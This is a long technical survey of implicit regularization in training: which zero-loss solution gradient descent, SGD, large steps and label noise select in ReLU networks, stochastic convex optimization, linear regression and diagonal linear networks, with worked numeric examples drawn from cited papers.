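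This sum is also related to a norm of the function that the network computes. Let w be a hidden neuron's input weights and a its output weight. The *variation norm* of a function is the smallest total of |a|·‖w‖ over the hidden neurons of any network that computes it, including infinitely wide ones. Among networks that fit the data, the smallest sum of squared parameters is twice the smallest variation norm. So for perpendicular inputs, training minimizes a norm in the original sense.

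Suppose the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with targets 1 and 2. While the neurons are still tiny, the ones that are active on both inputs and have a positive output weight turn toward the direction 1·(1, 0) + 2·(0, 1) = (1, 2). They then grow in that direction until they fit both targets. Together they act as one neuron with vw = (1, 2), and their squared parameters add up to 2√5 ≈ 4.47. If there are also negative targets, a second group of neurons fits those, usually at a different time, so the loss can stay level between the two phases.

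A single neuron must be able to fit all the positive targets, so at least one neuron with a positive output weight has to start active on all the examples with positive targets. Likewise, at least one neuron with a negative output weight has to start active on all the examples with negative targets. If no neuron in the example started active on both inputs, separate neurons would fit the two targets, and the squared parameters would sum to 6 instead of 4.47.

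Boursier and colleagues showed that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. With perpendicular inputs and 20 positive targets, a random neuron has about a one in two million chance of meeting it, so the width has to grow exponentially with the number of examples. The starting scale also has to shrink exponentially. They expect narrower networks still to reach zero loss, but not with the smallest norm.

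Perpendicular inputs help because fitting one example doesn't change a neuron's score w·x on another. In Vardi and Shamir's problem, the score on the third example rose and then fell as the neuron fit the first two.

### Inputs that point in similar directions

Boursier and colleagues believed that their result holds beyond perpendicular inputs, apart from some degenerate cases. *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (Chistikov, Englert and Lazić, 2023) shows that it can fail. The targets in that paper are the outputs of a single "teacher" neuron with a weight vector of length 1, and every input is within 45 degrees of that vector. The paper proves that, under mild further conditions, a network of any width trained from small, balanced weights converges to zero loss. In the limit as the starting weights shrink to zero, all the trained network's nonzero neurons point in the teacher's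 direction, so the hidden weight matrix has rank 1.

The squared parameters of this solution sum to 2. Whether another zero-loss network has a smaller sum depends on the angles in the data. One example uses the teacher (0.866, 0, −0.5) and the following three inputs.

| Input | Target | Neuron (0.816, 0, 0) | Neuron (0, 0.071, 0) | Neuron (0, −0.083, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.7, 0) | 0.866 | 0.816 | 0.05 | 0 |
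| (1, −0.6, 0) | 0.866 | 0.816 | 0 | 0.05 |
| (1, 0, 0.1) | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0 | 0 |

The three neurons in the table, each written as the product of its two layers, also fit all the targets. With balanced layers, their squared parameters add up to only 1.94. But their hidden weight matrix has rank 2, and training doesn't find this solution. Training therefore selects the solution of lowest rank over the one with the smallest norm, whereas in Timor, Vardi and Shamir's problem with two examples it selected a smaller norm over a lower rank. Chistikov and colleagues suggest that their result might be seen as refuting Boursier and colleagues' conjecture.

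### Which examples determine the solution

If we let the penalty depend on the data, we need a rule that is simpler than training. Lee and colleagues divide weight space into regions by which examples are active. Inside a region, the loss is that of linear regression on the active examples, and the inactive examples have no influence. They call the examples that are active at a local minimum *support vectors*, because these alone are enough to compute the solution if their inputs span the space.

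Training on Vardi and Shamir's problem ends with the first two examples as support vectors. These two don't determine w₃, so we also need to know where the weights entered the final region. The endpoint is the zero-loss solution closest to that point. For this problem, an explicit formula gives the path before the switch, but in general we would have to follow the changes one by one.

The shortest solution for a ReLU neuron also depends on a selection of examples, even though it involves no training. Suppose the first example is (1, 2) with target 2, and a second example has a negative target. A neuron with a positive output can't produce a negative number, so its best output on the second example is zero. If the second input is (−1, 0), the shortest solution for the first example alone, (0.4, 0.8), gives it a negative score, so the second example has no effect. If the second input is (2,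 −0.5), the same solution would give it a score of 0.4, so the shortest solution moves to (0.22, 0.89), where the score is zero.

*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* proves that this holds in general. The shortest solution is the minimum-norm linear fit to a subset of the examples, with the negative targets replaced by zeros. The subset contains every example with a positive target, but no explicit formula gives the other examples in it. We can still find the subset without training, because finding the shortest solution is a convex problem.

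### Random inputs in many dimensions

The same paper finds a simple rule for where training ends when the inputs are random and have many dimensions, which makes them nearly perpendicular. The rule applies to gradient descent with finite steps on one neuron whose output weight is fixed at 1. The number of dimensions must be much larger than the square of the number of examples, and the small starting weights must give a positive score on every example. The targets can be any nonzero numbers of comparable size.

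With high probability, after the first step the neuron is active on the examples with positive targets and inactive on the rest, and this never changes. Gradient descent then ends at the weights closest to w(1), the weights after the first step, among all those that fit the positive targets.

This gives a penalty, ‖w − w(1)‖, that depends on the data in a simple way. We can compute it with one gradient step and then find the endpoint by solving a system of linear equations, so it meets the practical standard for a penalty.

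The endpoint differs from the shortest solution because of the examples with negative targets. The neuron is active on them during the first step, which adds a negative multiple of each of their inputs to the weights. It is then inactive on them, so later steps never remove these contributions. The third example in Vardi and Shamir's problem had the same kind of lasting effect.

The paper proves upper and lower bounds on the distance between the two solutions. Up to constants that depend on the size of the targets, the distance is the square root of n/‖λ‖₁, where n is the number of examples with negative targets and ‖λ‖₁ is the sum of the eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix, which equals the average squared length of an input. For 100 such examples and inputs that have variance 1 in each of a million directions, the distance is on the order of √(100/1,000,000) = 0.01. A million dimensions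 may not be enough for the theorem to apply, because the requirement depends on a constant that the paper does not specify.

This distance is small in absolute terms but not relative to the shortest solution, which is also very short in this setting. For example, with 100 exactly perpendicular inputs of squared length one million, 50 with target 1 and 50 with target −1, the shortest solution has norm 0.0071. Gradient descent from a tiny start with a step size of 0.5 divided by one million ends about 0.0035 away from it, which is half its length. The two solutions agree on new random inputs mainly because both typically output less than 0.01.

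In this perpendicular example, the gap comes from the finite step size. With infinitely small steps, the neuron would switch off for each negative target as soon as its score reached zero, and almost no gap would remain. The theorem requires the step size to be within a constant factor of 1/‖λ‖₁, which excludes such small steps. Its lower bound on the distance therefore applies to gradient descent with step sizes in that range, not to gradient flow.

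A second neuron with a fixed output weight of −1 lets the model fit negative targets too. Each neuron then fits the examples whose targets match its sign and keeps a lasting contribution from the other examples. The paper shows that training never ends exactly at the minimum-norm solution.

The assumption about the start is restrictive. In the paper's simulations, a neuron that began inactive on an example with a positive target stayed inactive on it, so training ended at a local minimum with a higher loss. With 50 positive targets and nearly perpendicular inputs, a random neuron has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵ of being active on all 50 examples. With more neurons, it is likely that at least one is active on each example. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (2025) uses this to prove that wider networks reach zero loss on such inputs, but doesn't determine which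 solution they reach. For more than two neurons, exact descriptions of the endpoint still require the neurons to start active on separate sets of examples. The case where the input dimension is only somewhat larger than the number of examples remains open.

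## Stochastic convex optimization, where penalties fail to explain generalization

The theorem on the single ReLU neuron shows that no fixed penalty describes where training ends. But researchers also wanted a penalty to explain why trained models do well on new data. Even a penalty that described the solution exactly might not explain this, and a training procedure could do well on new data without minimizing any penalty. *Stochastic convex optimization* is a simple setting for comparing what a penalty describes with what explains performance, because one form of gradient descent provably does well on new data there, while other ways of fitting the same training data can fail.

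### Learning from random convex losses

Each example z defines a loss f(w; z) that is convex in the weights w and has bounded slope. The examples come independently from an unknown distribution. The aim is to find weights, usually within a ball of radius 1, with a small *expected loss* F(w), the average of f over the distribution. The *excess loss* is the gap between F(w) and its smallest value.

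*Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) here goes through the T training examples once, takes one step per example with a step size of about 1/√T, and returns the average of the weights it visited. Its average excess loss is at most a constant times 1/√T, however many weights there are. With 10,000 examples, this bound is 0.01 times the constant.

Fitting the training examples does not give the same guarantee. *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* (Amir, Koren and Livni, 2021) describes an example by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues in which z is a list of d coin flips, each 0 or 1, and the loss is the sum of z_k·w_k². With 10 examples and 10,000 weights, about ten coordinates have z_k = 0 in every example. Setting one of those weights to 1 and the rest to 0 gives a training loss of zero but an expected loss of 1/2. Setting every weight to 0 makes both losses zero.

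An explicit penalty solves this problem. If we add the squared Euclidean norm with a coefficient of about 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, the exact minimizer has an excess loss on the order of 1/√n. SGD does equally well without a penalty, so it might be minimizing one implicitly. Dauber, Feder, Koren and Livni tested this hypothesis.

### A plateau where gradient descent misses the nearest minimizer

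Their main tool is a convex loss with two weights whose minimizers form a segment from (0, 1) to (b, 1). The loss is half the squared distance to this segment, but the squared length of a vector (p, q) is p² + pq + q² instead of p² + q². With very small steps from the origin, gradient descent goes through these stages:

1. By this distance, the point on the line w₂ = 1 closest to the origin is (−0.5, 1), which lies outside the segment. The closest minimizer is therefore the left end, (0, 1), and the weights start moving in the direction (0.5, 1), up and to the right.
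2. At about (0.19, 0.62), the closest minimizer begins to lie inside the segment. The gradient is then vertical, so w₁ stays at 0.19 while w₂ rises.
3. If b is at least 0.19, the weights end at (0.19, 1). If b is smaller, the right end of the segment eventually becomes the closest minimizer, and the weights end at (b, 1).

The minimizer closest to the start in Euclidean distance is (0, 1), so for small b gradient descent ends at the farthest minimizer. If the minimizers filled the whole line, the gradient would always be vertical and the weights would end at (0, 1), as in linear regression. An earlier example by Suggala and colleagues showed a similar failure for gradient flow. Dauber and colleagues proved their result for every fixed step size below 1, with b up to 0.025.

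### Penalties fixed in advance

Dauber and colleagues call a penalty *admissible* if it satisfies the three conditions given earlier. The minimum of zero only fixes the scale. The penalty must vary away from the origin because training starts there and may stay there if the origin already minimizes the loss, so a penalty that singles out only the origin would be uninformative. The three conditions, including the one on small moves, still allow functions that are neither continuous nor convex, such as the number of nonzero weights.

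For every admissible penalty, there is a convex loss on which SGD ends at a minimizer with a higher penalty than some other minimizer. The proof compares two losses that share the same minimizers, for example the segment from (0, 1) to (0.02, 1). Training ends at (0, 1) if the loss uses ordinary Euclidean distance and at (0.02, 1) if it uses the skewed distance. A penalty that described both runs would have to take the same value at both points. Because the same argument works with any small value in place of 0.02, the penalty could not change under any short move at a right angle to the weight vector. As with the ReLU neuron, such moves connect all nonzero weight vectors, so the penalty would have to be constant, which admissibility rules out.

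*Strongly convex* penalties, such as the squared Euclidean norm, curve upward by at least a fixed amount λ in every direction. They fail because each has a single minimum on the segment, and one of the two losses always leads training to a point well away from it. The penalty at that point exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to λ.

In all these problems, every example has the same loss function, so the training loss equals the expected loss. Generalization is trivial because every minimizer does perfectly on new data. The theorem is therefore about describing the solution.

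### Penalties chosen for the distribution

If the penalty can depend on the distribution but not on the sample, a problem with only one loss is no longer a counterexample. SGD always ends at the same point on such a problem, so we can choose a penalty with its minimum there. Dauber and colleagues therefore constructed a problem in which SGD's endpoint is random.

The construction groups the weights into pairs. Each example concerns one randomly chosen pair, and a coin flip selects the direction v = (1/4, 3/4) or v = (0, 3/4). The loss falls along v and reaches zero within a very short distance. When SGD first sees an example for a pair, it moves that pair from (0, 0) to η·v, where η is the step size. At both possible positions, the loss is zero for either direction, so later examples for the same pair have no effect.

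Suppose there are 500 pairs and 100 examples, the step size is 0.1, and we use the final weights instead of the average. SGD then visits about 91 pairs, and each ends in one of two positions. All 2⁹¹ combinations fit the training data exactly. If every coin flip had gone the other way, SGD would have ended about 0.24 away, while the norm of the weights is about 0.73. This distance stays the same as the sample grows if the number of pairs grows with it and the step size is 1/√T.

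The two outcomes are equally likely, and each fits both samples. If their penalties differ, SGD ends at the one with the higher penalty half the time. If their penalties are equal, a strongly convex penalty is lower at their midpoint, which also fits the data. So no strongly convex penalty describes SGD on this distribution, even one designed for it. The theorem gives a failure probability of at least 0.1 when the number of weights is more than a tenth of the number of examples.

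### What it would take to explain good performance

Other penalties can have ties, so one that gives all the combinations the same value does describe the result, but it may not explain why SGD does well. For example, SGD stays inside the unit ball, but so does the bad solution in the coin-flip problem.

Dauber and colleagues propose a test based on the set K of all weights whose training loss and penalty are both no higher than those of SGD's output. If the penalty explains why SGD's output performs well, every member of K should perform well too. They call K *statistically complex* if there is a distribution of convex losses for which, with probability at least 1/10 over the sample, K contains weights with zero training loss but an expected loss above some ε.

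For a slightly modified version of the problem with pairs, they prove that K is statistically complex for samples of size 2T, whatever the penalty.

1. Rank all combinations of positions by their penalty. SGD's combination is random, so with probability at least one half, at least half of all combinations have a penalty no higher than its own. K contains all of these.
2. The combinations are the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Feldman had constructed a distribution for which, if the sample size is below a sixth of the dimension, some corner is likely to have zero training loss and an expected loss of 1/4. A version of this result holds for any half of the corners.
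3. This covers only samples of about T/6. To reach 2T, each example covers several pairs at once, so SGD moves more pairs.

The test is demanding because it checks K on every distribution of convex losses, not only the one SGD was trained on. In the problem with pairs, all the combinations do equally well on new examples, and they can do badly only on Feldman's distribution. Dauber and colleagues recognize that, with a suitable penalty, every member of K may do well on a given problem, but they think the explanation then depends on the structure of the problem as well as on the penalty. Similarly, the ℓ1 norm explains good performance in diagonal networks only if the true weights are sparse.

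The proven effect is also small. With a step size of 1/√T, the theorem's ε is below 10⁻⁵, although it doesn't shrink as the sample grows.

### Objections and limits

Kale, Sekhari and Sridharan (2021), in *SGD*, object that the gap in the theorem's result on fixed penalties can be vanishingly small. For the squared Euclidean norm, the proven gap in the penalized loss is only as large as the penalty's coefficient, which normally shrinks as the sample grows, so SGD might still approximately minimize that loss. They also point out that minimizing a penalized loss works in this setting, so the theorem doesn't show that SGD can learn where penalties fail.

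They proved a result that avoids both objections. For any penalty fixed in advance, there is a problem where SGD's excess loss shrinks as 1/√n, while the minimizer of the penalized training loss has a constant excess loss. Each example in their construction has a sign y, which is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and a list x of d coin flips. The loss is y times the length of x ⊙ (w − e₁), where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and e₁ is the vector with a 1 in the first position. The expected loss is smallest at e₁.

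If d is larger than 2ⁿ, there is probably a coordinate that is 0 in every positive example and 1 in every negative one. Starting from e₁, raising that coordinate's weight to a lowers the training loss by about 0.4a but raises the expected loss by 0.1a. A squared Euclidean penalty strong enough to prevent this also pulls the weights far from e₁. Kale and colleagues extend the argument to every penalty, and to coefficients chosen after seeing the sample. To do so, they give up convexity of the individual losses and keep only the expected loss convex, which is enough for SGD's guarantee but makes the training loss much harder to use. They also build a two-layer ReLU network with this property, but say it would be a stretch to claim that practical networks resemble their constructions.

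When there are many more examples than weights, training loss and expected loss are close everywhere in the unit ball. Every solution in the ball that fits the sample then does well on new data, so confinement to the ball is enough to explain generalization. Dauber and colleagues left open whether a strongly convex penalty chosen for the distribution could describe SGD in this case. Their partial answer uses two weights and non-convex losses whose expected value is zero everywhere, so there is nothing to learn. SGD moves at random in a square, and once it leaves, one of the two weights stops changing. The training loss outside the square doesn't depend on that weight, so SGD often misses the solution with the lowest penalty.

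### Full-batch gradient descent

Gradient descent on the whole training set has no comparable guarantee at the usual settings. Amir and colleagues proved that its excess loss after T steps of size η can be as large as η√T + 1/(ηT), up to a constant factor. Their proof extends the coin-flip problem with a term that makes gradient descent change one misleading weight after another. With η = 1/√T, the first term is 1, so the method can overfit badly.

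A known upper bound adds the term ηT/n. With 10,000 examples, setting η = 10⁻⁶ and T = 10⁸ makes all three terms equal to 0.01. Ignoring constants, full-batch gradient descent therefore needs 10⁸ steps, each using every example, to match the guarantee that SGD reaches in 10,000 steps of one example each.

Adding an explicit squared Euclidean penalty did not reduce the number of steps needed. For a standard schedule of step sizes, Amir and colleagues proved a lower bound on the error of 1/(λ√T) + λ, where λ is the penalty's coefficient. With the best choice of λ, the bound is T^(−1/4), so an error of 0.01 again takes 10⁸ steps. The exact minimizer of the penalized loss does well on new data, but a point close to the minimum may not. Amir and colleagues found it natural to conjecture that very small steps act as an implicit penalty, but noted that Dauber and colleagues' results rule out any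 penalty that ignores the distribution. They left open whether a penalty that depends on the distribution could explain the success of full-batch gradient descent.

Amir and colleagues needed a dimension exponential in the sample size to show these failures, but later work reduced it. *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients* (Schliserman, 2024) reports failures when the dimension is about the square of the sample size. In *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Livni (2024) proved that with common settings the error can be on the order of d/m + 1/√m for m examples in dimension d, which is as bad as the worst method that only minimizes the training loss. These results concern non-smooth losses, whose slope can change abruptly. Livni notes that the term η√T no longer governs stability when the loss is smooth.

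Schliserman also reports problems where one-pass SGD does as well as possible on new data but fits its own training sample poorly. Claims about which zero-loss solution SGD selects don't apply to these problems, because SGD doesn't reach one.

*All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) constructs a problem with 6m weights for m training examples. With probability at least one half, every solution whose training loss is within about m^(−3/2) of the minimum has an excess loss that does not shrink as m grows. The exact minimizer is unique, so a penalty cannot select a better one. Successful methods avoid overfitting here by not fitting the sample too closely. With 10,000 examples, they stop about 0.01 above the minimum training loss, whereas the failure result covers solutions within about 10⁻⁶ of it.

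For full-batch gradient descent, Burla and Livni proved a lower bound on the error of √(ηT/m^1.5). With 10,000 examples, this is 0.01 at ηT = 100, 0.1 at ηT = 10,000, and constant at ηT = 1,000,000. The known upper bound is already constant at ηT = 10,000, so how fast overfitting sets in remains open. Burla and Livni stress that they show such problems exist, not that convex problems are typically like this.

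### Early stopping in linear regression

Implicit regularization looks better in linear regression. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026) compares gradient descent stopped at time t with ridge regression, which uses an explicit Euclidean penalty. It assumes that the true relationship is linear and the inputs satisfy certain independence conditions. If t is inversely proportional to the ridge coefficient λ, the excess loss of gradient descent is at most a constant times that of ridge regression. On some natural problems, it is smaller than that of ridge regression by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size, even when ridge uses the best λ.

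A calculation for gradient flow suggests why. In a direction where the training inputs have mean square μ, gradient flow leaves a fraction e^(−μt) of the true weight unlearned at time t, while ridge regression with penalty λ leaves λ/(λ + μ). Let λ = 1/t. In a strong direction with μ = 10/t, the fraction is 0.00005 for gradient flow and 0.09 for ridge. In a weak direction with μ = 0.1/t, it is about 0.9 for both. Gradient flow therefore learns the strong directions almost completely, while shrinking the weights in the weak ones about as much as ridge does.

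Gradient descent has no such general advantage over SGD. Wu and colleagues found linear regression problems where SGD is better by a factor that grows as a power of the sample size, even when gradient descent is stopped at the best time. When the variances of the input directions decay quickly and without large jumps, gradient descent is at most a constant factor worse than SGD.

Wu and colleagues also cite an earlier result that, for every smooth convex loss, the path of gradient descent and the path of Euclidean-penalized solutions differ in direction by at most 45 degrees and in norm by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415. The plateau of Dauber and colleagues is smooth, and gradient descent on it ends at (0.19, 1), which is 11 degrees from the nearest minimizer and has a 2% larger norm. Their theorems rule out an exact penalty, but the Euclidean norm still approximately describes gradient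 descent on smooth convex losses.

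## How step size and gradient noise change the solution

When linear regression starts from zero and trains to zero loss, the step size and the order of the examples don't affect the endpoint. In the diagonal network, a larger step moves the endpoint even with the same model, data and starting weights, and so does computing each gradient from one random example instead of all of them. We can write both effects in this network as changes to the penalty Q_α, but we have to follow the training run to find out what the changed penalty is.

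### Finite steps shrink a product that gradient flow conserves

The penalty Q_α depends on α because gradient flow keeps each product u_i·v_i at its starting value α². Gradient descent with step size η does not. If r is the current error on the single training example, one step multiplies u_i by 1 − 2ηrx_i and v_i by 1 + 2ηrx_i, so it multiplies their product by

1 − 4η²r²x_i².

Unless the steps are very large, every step therefore lowers the product a little. As η shrinks, the total reduction vanishes, because the number of steps grows only as 1/η while each reduction is proportional to η². For the running example, x = (1, 2) and y = 2, a start at α² = 0.1 gives these endpoints:

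| Step size η | Weights at the end | Final u₁·v₁ | Final u₂·v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| limit at zero | (0.26, 0.87) | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.05 | (0.29, 0.86) | 0.092 | 0.069 |
| 0.10 | (0.31, 0.84) | 0.079 | 0.027 |

Under gradient flow, a smaller α moved the endpoint toward the sparse solution (0, 1). Here both products u_i·v_i shrink, but the endpoint moves away from that solution because they shrink unequally. When the products are small, the penalty is roughly a weighted ℓ1 norm in which |w_i| has coefficient ln(1/(u_i·v_i)). The second weight has the larger input and therefore larger gradients, which shrink its product faster. At η = 0.1, the coefficient of |w_2| is about 42% larger than that of |w_1|.

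*(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* (Even, Pesme and colleagues, 2023) proves the general version. If gradient descent converges to a zero-loss solution, that solution minimizes the gradient-flow penalty with the final products in place of α². This holds for any sequence of step sizes, whether the gradients come from all the examples or from random batches. The paper also proves that training converges when the steps stay below a bound that depends on the data.

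The theorem includes a correction that acts like a small shift of the starting weights. Even and colleagues show that, for reasonable step sizes, the shift is at most α² in each weight, and argue that we can roughly ignore it. It matters in the running example because α² is not small there. Without the correction, the products in the last row of the table would give (0.41, 0.79) instead of (0.31, 0.84).

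The proof follows the one for mirror descent, except that each step changes the potential as well as the weights, because the potential depends on the current products. The gradient of the current potential is still a weighted sum of the inputs, so when training stops at zero loss, the endpoint minimizes the last potential. Jacobs and colleagues list later papers that treat momentum and explicit penalties within the same framework.

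### Random examples act like a smaller start

Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, had already worked out the effect of gradient noise for small steps. The full-batch gradient averages the terms r_j·x_ji over the training examples j, so terms of opposite sign cancel. SGD with one example per step uses only one of these terms at a time. Because the reduction in u_i·v_i depends on the square of the gradient, terms that cancel in the full-batch gradient still contribute to the reduction under SGD.

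On average, the squared term is roughly m_i times the mean squared error, where m_i is the mean square of the i-th input over the training set. The mean squared error is twice the loss L. Adding up the reductions over the whole run gives an effective starting scale for each weight:

α_i(end) = α·exp(−4η·m_i·∫L dt),

where t is the step count times η. (Pesme and colleagues scale the loss differently, so their constant is 2.) SGD ends where gradient flow would have ended if it had started at this smaller scale. The integral is the loss accumulated along the path, so a run whose loss falls slowly behaves as if it had started closer to zero.

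They derived the formula for *stochastic gradient flow*, a continuous-time model in which random motion represents the sampling of examples. The derivation requires this motion to push the weights only along combinations of the inputs, as sampling noise does, so that the gradient of the potential stays a weighted sum of inputs. It would fail if the noise were equally strong in every direction. Sampling noise also disappears at zero loss, where every example has zero error, so training can converge with a constant step size. Pesme and colleagues proved that it does so with high probability if the step is small enough.

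For small α, the accumulated loss is on the order of ‖w‖₁·ln(‖w‖₁/α²), where w is the zero-loss solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm. Under a further assumption, α(end)/α is at most (α²/‖w‖₁)^ζ for some positive ζ, so the relative reduction in α is larger when α is already small. For very large α, Pesme and colleagues expect SGD and gradient flow to reach the same solution, which matches their experiments.

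The experiments testing the theory used 40 random Gaussian inputs and 100 weights, of which 5 were nonzero in the true model. Gradient descent and SGD used the same step size, the largest at which training still converged. SGD ended with a lower error on new data at every starting scale shown. In a further experiment, both methods started at α = 0.01, and the losses along the SGD run were used to compute the effective scale of each weight. Gradient descent restarted from those scales converged to nearly the same solution as SGD.

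This experiment also shows the weakness of the penalty. Writing it down requires the accumulated loss, which depends on every error during training and therefore on the random order of the examples. Two SGD runs on the same data therefore minimize different penalties. Pesme and colleagues acknowledge that the minimization problem "only makes sense a posteriori". This result is weaker than one that lets R depend only on the data, because here R also depends on the run.

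The description is still more informative than a penalty that is 0 at the endpoint and 1 elsewhere. If all the m_i are equal, only one number is unknown, and every small-step run must end on the curve of solutions that gradient flow reaches from different values of α. With 40 examples and 100 weights, the zero-loss solutions form a 60-dimensional set, so the theory excludes almost all of them before training starts. It also predicts that, among these runs, those with more accumulated loss end closer to the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm.

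### Why large steps help SGD and hurt full-batch descent

Even and colleagues used sparse regression problems with 20 Gaussian examples, 30 weights and 3 nonzero true weights, starting from α = 0.1. At small step sizes, SGD and full-batch gradient descent had about the same test error as gradient flow. As the step size rose toward the largest value at which training converged, SGD's test error fell while that of full-batch gradient descent rose.

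SGD and full-batch descent differ in how they spread the reduction of the products over the weights. The total reduction does not explain the difference between the two methods. For Gaussian inputs, the sum over all weights of ln(α²/(u_i·v_i)) is proportional to η/b, where b is the batch size. At the same step size, it is therefore about n times larger for SGD than for full-batch descent, but it grows with the step size for both.

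The squares of the first few gradients largely determine this spread, at least in Even and colleagues' simulations. We can calculate the expected square of the first gradient for their set-up if we assume that the three true weights all equal 1.

| Method | On a true nonzero weight | On any other weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-batch descent | 1.2 | 0.15 | 8 |
| SGD with one example | 5 | 3 | 1.7 |

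In full-batch descent, the gradient is large mainly on the weights the model should use. Their products shrink most, so the final penalty is heaviest on those weights, and training recovers the sparse solution poorly. A single random example produces a large gradient on nearly every weight. SGD therefore lowers all the products by similar amounts, and the penalty moves toward the ordinary ℓ1 norm. Even and colleagues checked this over 100 runs with 50 examples, 100 weights and 4 nonzero true weights. They could not analyze the sum of squared gradients over a whole run, so this part of the explanation relies on the simulations.

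The effects are strongest just below the step size at which training diverges. Near a minimum with curvature S, one step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηS. If S exceeds 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the weights overshoot the minimum and land farther from it with each step. Gradient descent can therefore settle only where the largest curvature, or *sharpness*, is at most 2/η.

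In another experiment, with 50 examples, 100 weights and 2 nonzero true weights, full-batch descent first followed gradient flow toward the sparse solution, where the sharpness was above 2/η. The two weights that should have been nonzero began to oscillate and drifted toward zero, and training converged at a solution with sharpness just below 2/η. The oscillations also kept the loss high for a long time, which greatly reduced the products. SGD near its own largest step size also fluctuated, but about equally across all the weights.

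The running example shows the same drift. The sharpness at a zero-loss solution is 4(u₁² + v₁²) + 16(u₂² + v₂²), which is at least 16 at the sparse solution (0, 1). With η = 0.15, the threshold is 13.3, which rules out every solution with w₁ below 0.67. Starting from α² = 0.1, the first six steps give predictions of 1.20, 2.50, 1.30, 2.49, 1.33 and 2.47 for the target 2. On the steps that overshoot, w₁ rises from 0.38 to 0.41 to 0.43, so training slowly moves toward the region where it can converge.

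### Label noise adds a second objective

Because sampling noise disappears at zero loss, SGD stops at whichever zero-loss point it reaches. *Label noise*, a fresh random error added to the target at every step, never disappears, so the parameters keep moving along the set of zero-loss points after they have fitted the data. Blanc and co-authors first analyzed this motion. Damian, Ma and Lee extended the analysis, as did Li, Wang and Arora. With one training example and a model output f(θ), the mechanism works as follows.

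1. At a zero-loss point, a random label error with standard deviation δ pushes θ along ∇f, the gradient of the output. The loss curves in this direction, and its curvature is S = ‖∇f‖².
2. The loss pulls θ back. The pushes and the pull balance when the displacement has a variance of about ηδ²/2.
3. At a displacement z, the loss is about ½Sz². The curvature S changes along the zero-loss set, so the loss now has a slope of ½z²∇S along the set, and gradient descent moves toward smaller S.
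4. On average, each step moves θ along the zero-loss set by −(η²δ²/4)∇S.

The last line is gradient descent on S with a tiny step size. With many examples, S becomes the average of ‖∇f‖² over the training inputs, which is also the sum of the curvatures of the loss. Label noise therefore adds a second objective. Training first fits the data and then, much more slowly, moves toward flatter zero-loss points. S is a true objective for the endpoint, and we can write it down without running the training.

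But the objective depends on the data. In the running example, the smallest value of S for given weights w is 4(|w₁| + 4|w₂|). The factor 4 in front of |w₂| is the square of the second input number. Minimizing this weighted ℓ1 norm over the zero-loss solutions gives (2, 0), where S is 8. A run that starts at the gradient-flow endpoint for α² = 0.1 moves there gradually:

| 4η²δ² times the number of steps | Average weights | Curvature S |
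|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.26, 0.87) | 15.6 |
| 1 | (0.69, 0.65) | 13.2 |
| 2 | (1.34, 0.33) | 10.6 |
| 3 | (1.83, 0.08) | 8.7 |
| limit | (2, 0) | 8 |

With η = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, the network fits the data in a few dozen steps, and each row after the first comes 10,000 steps after the previous one. The same network, trained on the same example, has approached (0.4, 0.8) from a large initialization, (0, 1) from a very small one, and (2, 0) with label noise.

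The formula of Pesme and colleagues gives the same result. Label noise adds a constant to the loss inside the integral, so the effective scales α_i keep falling, at rates proportional to m_i. In the limit, the penalty is a weighted ℓ1 norm, with each |w_i| multiplied by m_i. In their Gaussian data the m_i are nearly equal, so label noise favored the ordinary ℓ1 solution and improved the recovery of sparse weights. They warn that too much label noise can slow training severely or prevent convergence.

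For label noise in general, the slow motion is itself a gradient descent, so it may stop at a local minimum of S, and which one it finds can depend on where training first reached zero loss. According to *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024), the existing analyses of label noise hold only in limiting regimes, such as a vanishing step size, and only once the loss is already close to zero.

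### Large steps without noise

Cohen and colleagues study full-batch gradient descent on neural networks, where the sharpness S tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η. The weights then start to oscillate, but training doesn't diverge, because the third step of the label-noise argument also applies to oscillation. If the weights oscillate along the sharpest direction with variance σ², their average motion gains a term −η(σ²/2)∇S, which lowers the sharpness.

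Here the variance adjusts itself, whereas with label noise η and δ fix it. When S is above 2/η, the swings grow and push S down, and when S is below 2/η, they shrink. Averaged over these cycles, training follows what Cohen and colleagues call a *central flow*, which is the same as gradient flow while S is below 2/η. Once S reaches 2/η, σ² takes whatever value keeps S from rising further.

The derivation of the central flow is informal, but in experiments the flow accurately predicted long training runs of real networks. An earlier correction to gradient flow, which penalizes the squared length of the gradient, was only slightly more accurate than plain gradient flow before the sharpness reached 2/η, and it failed afterwards.

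Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, looked for a setting in which the central flow is the exact limit of gradient descent. The loss has the form g + εh, where g forms a valley with a flat floor and the small term εh drives slow motion along the floor. One example is ½(y + x)x² − ε(x + y), trained with η = 0.3. The floor is the line x = 0, where the sharpness equals y. Gradient flow would increase y forever, but under gradient descent y fluctuates and then stops at 2/0.3 ≈ 6.67.

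The motion has three time scales. With ε = 0.01, the weights jump across the valley at every step, the sharpness fluctuates around 2/η over roughly 10 steps, and the weights move along the valley floor over roughly 100 steps. As ε shrinks, the average path approaches the gradient flow of h along the floor, restricted to points with sharpness at most 2/η. Berthier derived this by matching terms of equal order, without bounding the remainder, and describes the results as conjectures with strong supporting evidence. The derivation also assumes that the limiting path stays where the sharpness is at most 2/η, and Berthier notes that artificial examples can violate this assumption.

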